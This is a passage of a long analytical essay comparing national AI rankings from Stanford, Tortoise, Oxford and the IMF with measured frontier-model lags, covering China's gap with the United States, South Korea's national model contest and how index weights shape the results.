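| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points on the first three benchmarks and four points on the last six. It beats Opus 4.6 on four of those six. The apparent gap therefore depends on the subject tested, ranging from almost nothing in mathematics to very large in cybersecurity.

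DeepSeek's own report did not include the first three benchmarks. On the tests it did include, V4 appeared about as capable as American models from two months earlier, so the choice of tests accounts for much of the difference between a two-month and an eight-month lag. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out the simplest kind of bias. It also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

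PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. But outsiders also cannot check whether the tasks are fair. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, so a similar test by an independent body would be valuable.

CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. Each 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

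Each of those two scores has a margin of error of only 28 points, but that margin doesn't cover the choice of tests or weights. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, so its single cybersecurity benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Simply averaging the percentages puts GPT-5.5 ahead of V4 by 20 percentage points if the five domains are weighted equally, and by 14 if the nine benchmarks are weighted equally.

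The conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed" also fits some benchmarks in Stanford's own report much better than others. On SWE-bench Verified, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax was one percentage point behind the leading American model in early 2026. On Vibe Code Bench, where a model must build a complete web application, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 trailed the leader by about 25 points. All 15 models on the report's ARC-AGI-2 chart came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

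CAISI's estimate is the better guide to how far China trails the frontier, because it uses hard tasks, includes tests that developers could not prepare for, and expresses the gap as a length of time. It also suggests that the American lead has tended to stay at roughly eight months. If so, Chinese labs have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but have not caught up. That would mean Stanford went too far in suggesting that China was dropping out of contention in 2024 and that it had drawn level by 2026.

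### The right order and the wrong distance

The scale indices deserve only modest credit for ranking the United States first and China second, since Raconteur notes that the two countries have held those places in every edition of the Tortoise index since 2019. The indices also placed China clearly ahead of every country below it, which was a less trivial success. Stanford HAI's 2026 report confirms that model production remains concentrated in the United States and China.

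The readiness indices fail as rankings of frontier capability, since Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom scored higher than China on both. Comparison tables still encourage readers to use them as such rankings. Haag put Stanford's scores beside the IMF's and Oxford's to give a first view of AI competition, but warned that weighting and averaging can obscure what matters.

Distance is harder to judge, because an index point has no fixed equivalent in months. Gaps within one index can still be compared, since shifting or stretching the whole scale would not change which gap is larger. On the Tortoise index, China was 46 points below the United States and only 22 above third-placed Singapore. On Stanford's, it was 30 points below the United States and 13 above the third-placed United Kingdom. Both indexes placed China closer to the third country than to the first. In frontier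 models, however, China trails the United States by about eight months, which is much closer than it is to Singapore, which has no frontier lab.

Adjusting for country size explains little of this gap. About a quarter of the Tortoise score measures intensity, or AI activity relative to a country's population or economy, and China scored only 33 on that part. This lowers its overall score, even though a large population does not make a country's models weaker. But if the Tortoise score is a plain weighted average, counting scale alone would raise China's score only from 54 to 61 [(54 − 0.25 × 33) ÷ 0.75]. If Tortoise also rescales the final scores so that the leader gets 100, China's score for scale would be about 56.

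A more basic problem is that the indices add up activity across a country, whereas the frontier lag depends on its single best model. If one country produced 60 good models and another produced only one, slightly better than any of the 60, the first would score far higher on a count of models, but the second would hold the frontier. DeepSeek could change China's position with one outstanding model, without China matching the American total of 61.

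The indicators also measured Chinese investment poorly. Stanford's figures cover private investment, and Lynch warns that they probably understate Chinese spending because the state invests through government guidance funds. Haag cites research that puts investment by these funds at $912 billion across several sectors, including about $184 billion for nearly 10,000 AI-related companies. These totals cover many years, and some of the money may have been badly spent, but they are large compared with the $7.8 billion of private investment in 2023.

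The scores can also misjudge computing power. Stanford's 2024 release took its supercomputer indicators from the Top500, a public list of the world's most powerful machines. According to Haag, China stopped reporting to the list around 2023. A country that stops reporting can lose points even if its computing power hasn't fallen. Haag also cites local reports from March 2025 suggesting that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources stood idle, so a full count of Chinese data centres would have overstated the country's usable capacity.

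The indicators and the outcome then moved in opposite directions. American private AI investment was 8.7 times China's in 2023. By 2025 it was 23 times China's, $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. The same report called the model gap closed. Even CAISI's more cautious estimate doesn't show the frontier lag growing by anything close to the near-tripling of the investment ratio.

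The overall Stanford score followed investment more than model performance. Outlook Business's *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports scores of 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China in the November 2025 release. China's score fell from 57% of the American score to 47%. The new scores covered 2024, which ended three weeks before R1 appeared.

### How much did the methods change?

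The fall from 57% to 47% is not a reliable measure of change because Stanford revised the index between the two releases. AI Spectrum India reports that Stanford cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into one talent pillar. Fattorini and colleagues call the result a "streamlined indicator set".

A small calculation with Stanford's figures for 2023 shows how much such choices can matter. It gives three indicators equal weight and assumes that the lowest-scoring country has zero on each. The United States gets 100 for notable models, 100 for private investment and about 34 for patents. China gets about 25, 12 and 100.

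| Indicators in the index | US score | China's score | China's score as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, investment and patents | 78 | 45 | 58% |
| Models and investment | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Models and patents | 67 | 62 | 93% |

Removing one of the three indicators can move China from 58% of the American score to 18% or 93%, depending on which one is removed, even though nothing in either country has changed. The real index has many more indicators, so removing one would matter less, but Stanford removed 19. A proper comparison would apply the new method to both years.

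Stanford recalculated its ranking for 2023, and two other countries each fell three places. The original ranking put the United Kingdom third and India fourth. India Weekly's *India rises to 3rd in Stanford’s 2025 Global AI Vibrancy Ranking* lists them as sixth and seventh in the recalculated version. The 2024 ranking placed India third and the United Kingdom fifth.

India Weekly therefore reported that India had risen four places and the United Kingdom had risen one. In the two rankings as Stanford first published them, before the revision, India rose one place and the United Kingdom fell two.

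Oxford's revision made the most difference to China. Cruz reported in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld that China came sixth in the 2025 edition with 75.55 points, up from 23rd a year earlier. Oxford had changed its method between the two editions. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars, according to the Tashkent Times. The 2025 edition had 69 in six, including new pillars for public sector adoption and for development and diffusion.

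At least seven of the 17 places China climbed came from other countries' scores falling. China's own score rose by only 3.5 points, to 75.55. That would have ranked 13th at best in 2024, when Japan was 12th with 75.75 and Canada was sixth with 78.18.

So many leading governments are unlikely to have become less ready for AI within a year, so the new method probably explains most of those seven places. It may also explain some or all of China's extra 3.5 points, though China could have made real progress in government use of AI during 2025. The other ten places could therefore reflect progress, the new method or both. Running the old method on the new data would show how much each contributed. Without that comparison, the jump is poor evidence that China became much more ready in a single year.

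A small revision to an index can change a country's rank. When the IMF launched its dashboard in June 2024, China was 31st and India 72nd, according to IndiaAI, an Indian government portal. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Taiwan and Macao, because too much of their data was missing. Haag later listed China as 30th and India as 71st. One of the nine had probably ranked above both countries, which would explain why each gained a place.

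None of the 2025 revisions can count as a successful prediction about DeepSeek, because they came after R1. In the three-indicator example, a designer who had heard that China was catching up could drop investment and report a score of 93%. The designer could easily do this in good faith, having decided after R1 that private investment had always been a misleading indicator.

Publishers still have good reason to revise their indexes, because keeping a bad indicator for continuity will keep producing bad results. But each revision starts a new track record and leaves the old one unchanged. Oxford's sixth place for China may prove an excellent guide to the next few years, and later events can test it. Publishers could make such tests easier by releasing scores under both the old and new methods for at least one edition.

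### Tortoise's forecast from 2019

Tortoise made one explicit prediction about China. When it launched its 54-country index in late 2019, it called China the fastest-growing country and expected it to overtake the United States in five to ten years "on its current trajectory", according to the South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race*. That would be between late 2024 and late 2029.

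The forecast did not specify a test, but the natural one is Tortoise's own score. China was far behind when the forecast window opened, with 54 points in the 2024 edition against 100 for the United States. To draw level by late 2029, it would have to close the gap by about nine points a year. The forecast could still come true, because almost three years remain, but the evidence from the early part of the window is against it.

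Frontier models give it a little more support. R1 briefly matched the top American model, and Stanford HAI counts several changes of lead since early 2025. A generous reader could count these as overtaking, but CAISI's results do not support a lasting change of leader, and a forecast that one country will "overtake" another should mean more than a few weeks at the top of one leaderboard.

Tortoise's 2019 forecast and Stanford's 2024 announcement both went wrong by relying on a trend. Tortoise expected China to keep growing rapidly and pass the United States, while Stanford treated growing American investment as a sign that China was falling further behind. A forecast that the United States would stay first, with China a fairly close second, would have been more accurate than either.

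## Why do countries without frontier labs rank so high?

Strong AI models add very little to a composite score, so a country can rank near the top without a frontier lab. Singapore came third in Tortoise's 2024 ranking, the United Arab Emirates came fifth in Stanford's ranking for 2023, and India came third in Stanford's ranking for 2024. None of them had a frontier lab at the time or has one now.

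Notable models counted for little in Stanford's 2023 scores. The United States had 61, which earned it full marks on that indicator, worth about 3.7 points of the overall score. That is less than the 4.5 points that separated the third-placed United Kingdom from the UAE. If the lowest country on that indicator had none, each model was worth about 0.06 points. A country whose only notable model was the best in the world would have gained those 0.06 points, plus a little from three other indicators about large models.

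Ranks also make small differences look large. According to loveMONEY, only eight points separated third-placed Singapore (32) from tenth-placed India (24) on Tortoise's index in 2024, so slightly higher scores on a few indicators could move a country up several places.

### Which countries had strong models in 2025?

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (November 2025) introduced an AI Frontier Index, which compares each country's best model with the best in the world. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* lists how far each of the seven lags behind the world's best model. The table shows those lags alongside the September 2024 Tortoise ranking, as reported in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy*.

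| Country | Tortoise rank, 2024 | Frontier lag, 2025 (months) | Rank by lag | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 5.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Singapore | 3 | No top-200 model | 9 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7.7 | 5 | 1 |
| France | 5 | 7.0 | 4 | 1 |
| South Korea | 6 | 5.9 | 3 | 9 |
| Germany | 7 | No top-200 model | 9 | 4 |
| Canada | 8 | 7.8 | 6 | 4 |
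| Israel | 9 | 11.6 | 7 | 4 |
| India | 10 | No top-200 model | 9 | 1 |

CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report* names three of the models on which the lags are based, which are OpenAI's GPT-5 for the United States, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus for China and AI21 Labs' Jamba Large 1.7 for Israel. Campus Technology reports that Microsoft calls all seven countries' models "frontier-level", but that label is too generous for a model that trails by almost a year. A place in the top 200 shows that a country can build a competitive model, which is a much lower standard than having a frontier lab.

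Microsoft's figure for China is plausible but slightly too favorable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI's test in spring 2026 found a gap of about eight months.

Microsoft has not updated the lags. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers how many people use AI and has no new table of models. The closest thing to an update covers only the United States, China and South Korea, and gives test scores rather than lags in months.

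### How well did the Tortoise ranking match the lags?

The last two columns of the table contain most of the calculation. Singapore, Germany and India have no measured lag, so they share the last three places, and each gets the average of 8, 9 and 10. For every country, we subtract one rank from the other and square the result. The squares add up to 60. The standard formula for *n* countries is:

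*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

For ten countries this gives 1 − 360 ÷ 990, or 0.64. The formula is slightly off when countries tie, and the exact value is 0.63.

The match looks better among only the seven countries with a lag. If we re-rank them from 1 to 7, the United Kingdom is third on Tortoise's index and fifth by lag, South Korea is fifth on the index and third by lag, and the other five match exactly. The squared rank differences add up to 8, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 48 ÷ 336, or 0.86.

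Removing the United States and China, whose ranks anyone could have predicted, changes the result most. The squared differences still add up to 60, because both countries contributed zero, but that total now comes from eight countries instead of ten. The correlation drops to 0.27. Two random orderings of eight countries would match at least that well about a quarter of the time.

These correlations are sensitive to small changes in the data or the choice of countries. Leaving out Singapore as well as the top two countries would raise the correlation from 0.27 to 0.70, so one country accounts for most of the mismatch. The United Kingdom and Canada are 0.1 months (about three days) apart, and swapping them would cut the correlation among the seven builders from 0.86 to 0.75. The published Tortoise scores are rounded, which gives South Korea the same score as Germany and Canada the same score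 as Israel. Treating those pairs as ties gives correlations of 0.85 for the seven builders, 0.59 for all ten countries and 0.19 without the top two.

The newest edition of the index, whose top ten Taiwan News lists, fits the same lags slightly better, with correlations of 0.86, 0.69 and 0.39. South Korea moved up to fifth, and the UAE replaced India in the top ten. But the 2024 edition came out more than a year before Microsoft's table, while this one came out in the same year, so its better fit is descriptive rather than predictive.

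The test also considers only countries that Tortoise ranked high, so it doesn't capture one of the index's successes. In 2024 Tortoise ranked 83 countries and put all seven on Microsoft's list in its top ten. Stanford's top ten for 2023 included five of the seven, leaving out Canada and Israel. Its other five were the UAE, India, Germany, Japan and Singapore. The world's ten largest economies also include five of the seven, leaving out South Korea and Israel. By this count, Tortoise was a better guide to where competitive models would come from than a list of the largest economies, and Stanford was only as good as that list.

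### Singapore, the UAE and India

Singapore ranks high in large part because its population is small. In the conference talk *Brainstorm AI Singapore 2024*, a Tortoise researcher said the country does very well on all the per-person indicators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Singapore and Switzerland first in the world for AI researchers and developers per person.

Intensity of this kind makes up about a quarter of the Tortoise score. If the score is a plain weighted average and Singapore scored 100 for intensity, intensity would supply 25 of its 32 points, and its scale score would be only about 9 [(32 − 25) ÷ 0.75]. If Singapore scored 80 for intensity, its scale score would be 16. The same calculation gave China a scale score of 61.

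Intensity is a sensible measure of how thoroughly a country has taken up AI. But training a frontier model takes many chips and engineers and a lot of money, however small the country's population. Singapore's best-known national models, the SEA-LION family, serve Southeast Asian languages, and many are adaptations of models from American and Chinese companies.

The UAE ranks fifth for a different reason. Middle East AI News' *UAE ranks 5th in new HAI global AI Index* breaks down the country's 22.72 points by pillar. The figures seem to be the points each pillar added to the total, so we can compare each one with that pillar's maximum.

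| Pillar | Points for the UAE | Most possible | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.61 | 28.57 | 2% |
| Economy | 5.40 | 22.86 | 24% |
| Infrastructure | 4.87 | 17.14 | 28% |
| The other five pillars together | 11.84 | 31.43 | 38% |

More than half of the UAE's score came from the five pillars with the lowest weights, which cover policy, responsible AI, education, public opinion and diversity. It earned almost nothing for research and development, slightly less than Saudi Arabia's 0.64. If a user weighted only research and development, the UAE would score about 2 out of 100.

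The UAE's economy score reflected real investment. ABC News cited Microsoft's plan to put $1.5 billion into G42, an Abu Dhabi company that runs data centres and built the Arabic-language model Jais. Stanford HAI pointed to the Technology Innovation Institute, the state-funded developer of the Falcon models. But no Emirati model made Microsoft's top 200 in 2025. If Microsoft used the same scale to rank models and to measure their lag, the UAE's best model was further behind the frontier than Israel's, which trailed by 11.6 months.

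India's high rank comes from its size. ABC News reported that Stanford credited India with a strong research community, growing investment and lively discussion of AI on social media. According to Arab News, Tortoise attributed India's first appearance in its top ten to a large and diverse AI workforce. A country of 1.4 billion people can produce many engineers and papers without any one company having enough computing power to train a frontier model. The government has backed domestic developers such as Sarvam AI, but India was also missing from Microsoft's list.

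The two scale indices have since diverged on India. Stanford's November 2025 release raised it to third, while the newest edition of the Tortoise index dropped it from tenth to 17th. The two indices usually agree closely, so a 14-place gap suggests that India's rank depends heavily on which activities a publisher counts.

Singapore, the UAE and India had not come near the frontier by summer 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines several benchmark results into a score called the Intelligence Index. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the two highest-scoring models from outside the United States and China were both South Korean, with 47 and 42 points. Any model from Singapore, the UAE or India that Artificial Analysis had tested therefore scored 42 or less. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) shows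 that the world's top three models had scored between 57 and 60 a month earlier. On this evidence, the "top-tier models" that Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) credits to the UAE are top-tier only by the standards of countries other than the United States and China.

### South Korea, the partial exception

South Korea strengthened its position as an AI developer after the rankings came out. Stanford had placed it seventh for 2023, behind India and the UAE, and Tortoise placed it sixth in 2024, behind Singapore. In 2025 it produced five notable models, third behind the United States (50) and China (30), according to The Korea Times (2026). It also led the world in AI patents per person, with about three times the US rate.

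Much of this progress came through a government contest. In August 2025, the government chose five teams, gave them computing power, data and money for hiring, and planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*). The goal was to match at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

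The best result came from Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees. Its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, and Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for it, including experiments, cost about $15 million. They call it the best openly available model from outside China. If countries were ranked by their best model that anyone can download, South Korea would have come second and the United States third.

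The contest's judges then eliminated Motif. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the science ministry kept three other teams on 18 August. The ministry scored the teams with a small composite index, weighted 40% for benchmarks, 35% for expert review and 25% for user testing. Motif came first on benchmarks and last on the other two. Kan and colleagues note that the experts graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", and that the users knew whose model they were testing.

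A government looking for its most capable model used a weighted average that ranked the best performer on capability tests last. The judges may have had good reasons, since a developer can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and a national programme also needs a company that will survive. National indices can mislead readers looking for frontier capability in the same way, because other criteria can outweigh it in the average.

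South Korea also trails the countries above it by much more than it leads the countries below it. In November 2026, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported a science ministry official's comparison of each country's best score on the Intelligence Index: 63 for the United States, 60 for China and 47 for South Korea (Ahn, 2026). The American score matches the one Money Today gave in August, so the comparison was probably some months old.

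South Korea was much further behind China on these scores than in Microsoft's table, where it trailed by less than three weeks. The gap here is 13 points, and Kan and colleagues say that a gap of ten or more has almost always corresponded to a step change in capability, like the one between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1. Converting the gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 47. South Korea was also far from its own target, because 95% of the American score would be 60, which China had already reached.

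The government has responded by planning to spend much more. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that it will invest 4.7 trillion won in a new project in 2027, most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Participating companies must match the public money. The project aims to compete with China's leading open models, which implies that Korea's current models don't.

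### Is Google DeepMind British or American?

The United Kingdom's place in any comparison of countries with and without frontier labs depends on Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, one of the world's leading families of models. The company has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014 and merged it with a large California research team in 2023.

Microsoft evidently counted DeepMind as American. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in the first half of 2025, scores 146 on Epoch AI's capability scale, while DeepSeek's V3.1 scores 139 and its successor V3.2-Exp scores 145. If Gemini had counted as British, the United Kingdom would have had a shorter lag than China, but Microsoft put the British lag at 7.7 months and the Chinese lag at 5.3. Stanford's count seems to follow the same rule, since the Korea Times reports only one notable British model for 2025.

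Epoch AI, too, lists DeepMind under the United States. One of its main findings, that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, depends on this choice. In its data, OpenAI's o1 held the lead for 98 days from 17 December 2024, or until 25 March 2025, when Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting DeepMind as British would put the United Kingdom in the lead that spring.

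Counting it that way makes the Tortoise ranking match the ranking by lag slightly better. If the United Kingdom moves to second place by lag, the rank correlation rises from 0.86 to 0.93 for the seven builders, and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the eight countries without the United States and China. Singapore still causes most of the disagreement.

Whether to credit DeepMind to Britain or the United States depends on the purpose. Its London staff pay British taxes, train British students and may later found British companies, so they belong in a measure of British talent. But Google decides what to release and supplies the chips, so a British government that wanted a model under its own control could not count on Gemini.

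A composite index can credit two countries for the same work, because a researcher in London adds to British talent while the model they work on adds to the American total. This may be one reason the United Kingdom's sub-scores are so uneven. Raconteur reports that it came fourth overall in 2024 but 16th for development. In the previous edition of the Global AI Index, according to Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index*, it was fifth for talent and for research but 24th for infrastructure.

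South Korea's contest used a strict definition of a national model. Kan and colleagues report that the government disqualified Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, because its model used image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen. Under that rule, any model that Singapore adapted from a foreign one would not count as Singapore's.

### Do strong ecosystems produce frontier models later?

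Publishers can fairly reply that they set out to measure "vibrancy" and "capacity", which cover much more than building models. On this view, Singapore and the UAE deserve high ranks because they use AI heavily. Microsoft finds that they lead the world in the share of people who use it.

A bolder defence is that a country with a strong ecosystem could build good models if it chose to. Motif's low costs lend this some support. Singapore and the UAE could easily afford $15 million, and Kan and colleagues argue that every major country could. A country without a strong model of its own may therefore have chosen to buy instead of build, which would be reasonable for a small country with access to American models.

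If high scores indicated such potential, though, some high-scoring countries should have moved towards the frontier by now. Of the eight countries ranked third to tenth in Tortoise's 2024 edition, only South Korea had a model that scored above 42 on the Intelligence Index two years later, if we count DeepMind as American. Nothing in the 2024 ranking suggested that South Korea would do better than the other seven, since three of them had ranked above it and three more had ranked immediately below it with nearly the same score.

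Two years is a short time to build a frontier lab, and some of these governments have only recently started to spend heavily. But predicting in September 2024 that no country besides the United States and China would have a frontier lab two years later would have been much simpler, and right about all eight.

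## Do strategy documents, regulation and research volume go with frontier capability?

Strategy documents and regulation have little to do with frontier capability. Egypt and Serbia get full marks for AI policy but have no competitive model, while France has one and scores below Nigeria on policy. Research volume is a better guide, but mainly because the United States and China lead on it. India produces a great deal of AI research but no model near the frontier. Even so, Stanford's index gives policy and public debate more weight than models and computing power.

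### How much each component counts

Fattorini and colleagues publish a weight for every pillar and indicator. Multiplying the two and grouping the results by subject gives this breakdown of Stanford's score for 2023:

| What the indicators cover | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|
| National strategies, AI laws and mentions of AI in parliament | 11.4% |
| Research on responsible AI | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | 5.7% |
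| Papers, citations and patents | 15.1% |
| AI models | 7.3% |
| Supercomputers | 8.8% |
| AI skills, hiring and migration | 7.6% |
| Investment and new companies | 15.2% |
| Everything else | 23.0% |

Policy, responsible AI and public opinion make up about 23% of the score, compared with 16% for models and supercomputers. The public opinion pillar counts social media posts about AI and measures how positive they are. The responsible AI pillar counts papers on topics such as fairness and privacy that researchers submitted to six conferences.

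No indicator separately counts the researchers who can design and train a frontier model. The closest is AI talent concentration, the share of a country's LinkedIn members who list AI skills or work in AI jobs. This measure counts an engineer who leads training runs at a frontier lab the same as someone who has just added an AI skill to their profile.

A single yes-or-no indicator can move a country several places. If the United Arab Emirates had never published a national AI strategy and nothing else had changed, it would have scored about 18.3 instead of 22.7 and ranked ninth instead of fifth.

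Oxford's 2024 index gave strategies even more weight. According to the Portulans Institute, Oxford averaged indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and pillars into the final score, with equal weights throughout. A national strategy was the only indicator in one of the government pillar's four dimensions, so it accounted for 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3%, of the score. Supercomputers were one of five indicators in one of another pillar's three dimensions, so they accounted for 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 2.2%. The index did not count models. The IMF's index leaves out models, supercomputers and AI strategies.

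Tortoise gave policy much less weight. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) lists Tortoise's 2023 weights as 4% for government strategy and 6% for "operating environment", which covers AI legislation and public trust. The rest went to research (26%), commercial activity (24%), talent (15%), development (14%) and infrastructure (11%).

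Campello and colleagues then recalculated the ranking with many random sets of weights and combined the results. The United States, China and Singapore kept the top three places, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh. Random weights give each of the seven pillars 14% on average, so policy counted for about 29% instead of 10%. Moving just one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure was enough to make Canada and South Korea swap places.

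### Who leads on policy?

On the 2024 Tortoise index, Saudi Arabia came first for government strategy and Italy first for operating environment. Neither country had a model in Microsoft's top 200 a year later. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024) reports that Saudi Arabia came 60th for talent, and EnterpriseAM gives its rank as 42nd for research and 26th for development.

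The two countries with the best models score differently on policy. Raconteur reports that the United States came first or second in every category. Saudi Arabia came first on strategy and Italy came first on operating environment, so the United States must have come second in both. China's scores in these two categories lowered its overall score.

Oxford's 2025 index allows a more detailed comparison because it scores every country on each pillar. The scores are in the corrected report by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), which replaced the December 2025 version and moved China from sixth place to eighth. The policy capacity pillar covers a government's AI policies, the resources behind them and its international cooperation. The table compares scores on three of the pillars with Microsoft's 2025 estimates of frontier lag.

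| Country | Policy capacity | AI infrastructure | Development and diffusion | Frontier lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 100 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Australia | 100 | 70.0 | 62.7 | No top-200 model |
| Serbia | 100 | 52.8 | 35.8 | No top-200 model |
| Egypt | 100 | 47.7 | 47.7 | No top-200 model |
| South Korea | 96 | 68.2 | 65.9 | 5.9 |
| United States | 92.5 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 0 |
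| China | 92.5 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 5.3 |
| Canada | 92.5 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 7.8 |
| Israel | 92 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 11.6 |
| France | 77.5 | 76.3 | 68.2 | 7.0 |

Chile and Denmark scored 92.5 for policy capacity, the same as the United States and China. Iran, Nigeria and Uzbekistan scored higher than France.

The development and diffusion pillar, which covers a country's AI industry, research and skills, is much better at identifying the countries that build models. Its top nine countries are the seven with a measured lag, plus Germany and Japan. Among those seven, the rank correlation between a higher pillar score and a shorter lag is 0.19 for policy capacity, 0.64 for development and diffusion, and 0.79 for AI infrastructure.

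Most of that advantage comes from ranking the United States and China first and second. Among the other five countries, the correlations are 0.2 for policy capacity, 0 for development and diffusion, and 0.4 for infrastructure. Five countries are too few to show that any of these pillars is better than the others. The scores and the lags also date from about the same time, so even a strong correlation would not show that the scores can forecast the lags.

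A larger sample shows a similar split between policy and technical activity. Campello and colleagues calculated the correlations between Tortoise's pillars for all 62 countries in the 2023 edition:

| Pillar | Research | Development | Commercial | Talent | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government strategy | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Operating environment | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
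| Research | – | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Government strategy accounts for only about 12% of the variation in development, while research accounts for about 73%. Campello and colleagues see the overlap between research and the other pillars as a flaw, because adding up pillars that measure much the same thing counts that thing more than once. The overlap also means the research pillar isn't independent evidence about development. As with other correlations of raw scores, the American lead probably makes the links between the technical pillars look stronger than they are for most countries.

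### The case for policy indicators

One good defence of policy indicators is that they serve a purpose other than predicting frontier capability. Oxford Insights now asks, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Egypt can use AI in its hospitals without training a frontier model, and sound policy may help it do so. In the 2025 report, the chief executive of Oxford Insights expects a clearer split between "model makers", a handful of countries that build the best AI, and "model takers", which manage its effects. Policy capacity is a reasonable thing to measure in model takers.

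Some policy also aims to make AI safer rather than more capable. A law that bans a dangerous use of AI may slow developers down and still be a good law. It would be unfair to call such a law a failure because its country has no frontier lab.

This defence is weaker for Stanford's indicators, which count laws regardless of what the laws do. A law that restricts AI and a law that pays for a supercomputer each add one to the total. Stanford also counts mentions of AI in parliament, so a speech calling for a ban raises the score as much as one calling for investment. These totals show how active lawmakers are, but not whether their laws make AI safer or help anyone to build it.

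Policy may also take many years to work. Iida and colleagues argue that governments making strong progress owe it to sustained effort rather than any single intervention. The countries that published AI strategies early provide a rough test of this idea. According to Campello and colleagues, Canada and Finland published theirs in 2017, and Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018. Of these six countries, only Canada, France and the United Kingdom had a model in Microsoft's top 200 by late 2025.

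Three out of six is far higher than the worldwide rate, since only seven countries had such a model. But all six were rich countries with good universities before they published their strategies, so their success is weak evidence of the strategies' effect. Comparing them with similar countries that published later would be more informative.

Government money can make a difference, as South Korea's model-building contest showed. EnterpriseAM attributes Saudi Arabia's first place for strategy to public AI investments that "significantly outrank those of the US and China". But public spending is a poor measure of total AI spending where private companies pay for most of the work. According to Stanford HAI, the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

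### What papers, citations and patents capture

The numbers of papers a country's researchers publish, citations those papers receive, and patents granted reflect the size of a research community more than the quality of its best work. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, counts as one publication, the same as any other paper.

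Citations partly correct for this, because researchers cite important papers more often. But Stanford uses total citations, not citations per paper, so a country can still score well by publishing a lot. Citations also take years to build up. Frontier labs often keep their most valuable methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1, so citation counts miss some of the most important research.

China shows both the value and the limits of these measures. In 2023, it published more AI journal and conference papers than any other country and far exceeded the United States in patents, but it produced only a quarter as many notable models as the United States. Iida and colleagues report that China's AI research output in 2024 matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and that 156 Chinese institutions each produced more than 50 papers.

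By 2025, China was producing 60% as many notable models as the United States. Its lead in papers and patents was a better clue to this rise than its low private investment. This is some evidence that research volume can come before strong models, but it is only one case.

By contrast, India ranked first in 2023 for citations of AI conference papers, second for AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and third for AI journal papers, but two years later it had no model in Microsoft's top 200. Its first place for conference citations added 2.9 points to its score on Stanford's index, about as much as 47 notable models would add.

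Stanford's Innovation sub-index includes papers, patents, models, code and infrastructure, but leaves out policy, public opinion and investment. China has 67% of the American score on this sub-index (53.08 against 79.20), compared with 57% on the overall index. Removing the other components therefore brings China closer to the United States, which fits later results better.

The Innovation Index doesn't improve the ranking below the top two countries. It puts India third and Japan fourth, and neither had a top-200 model in 2025. The sub-index covering policy and public debate is a worse guide, since it puts Belgium third with 55.92 points, not far behind the United States with 63.14.

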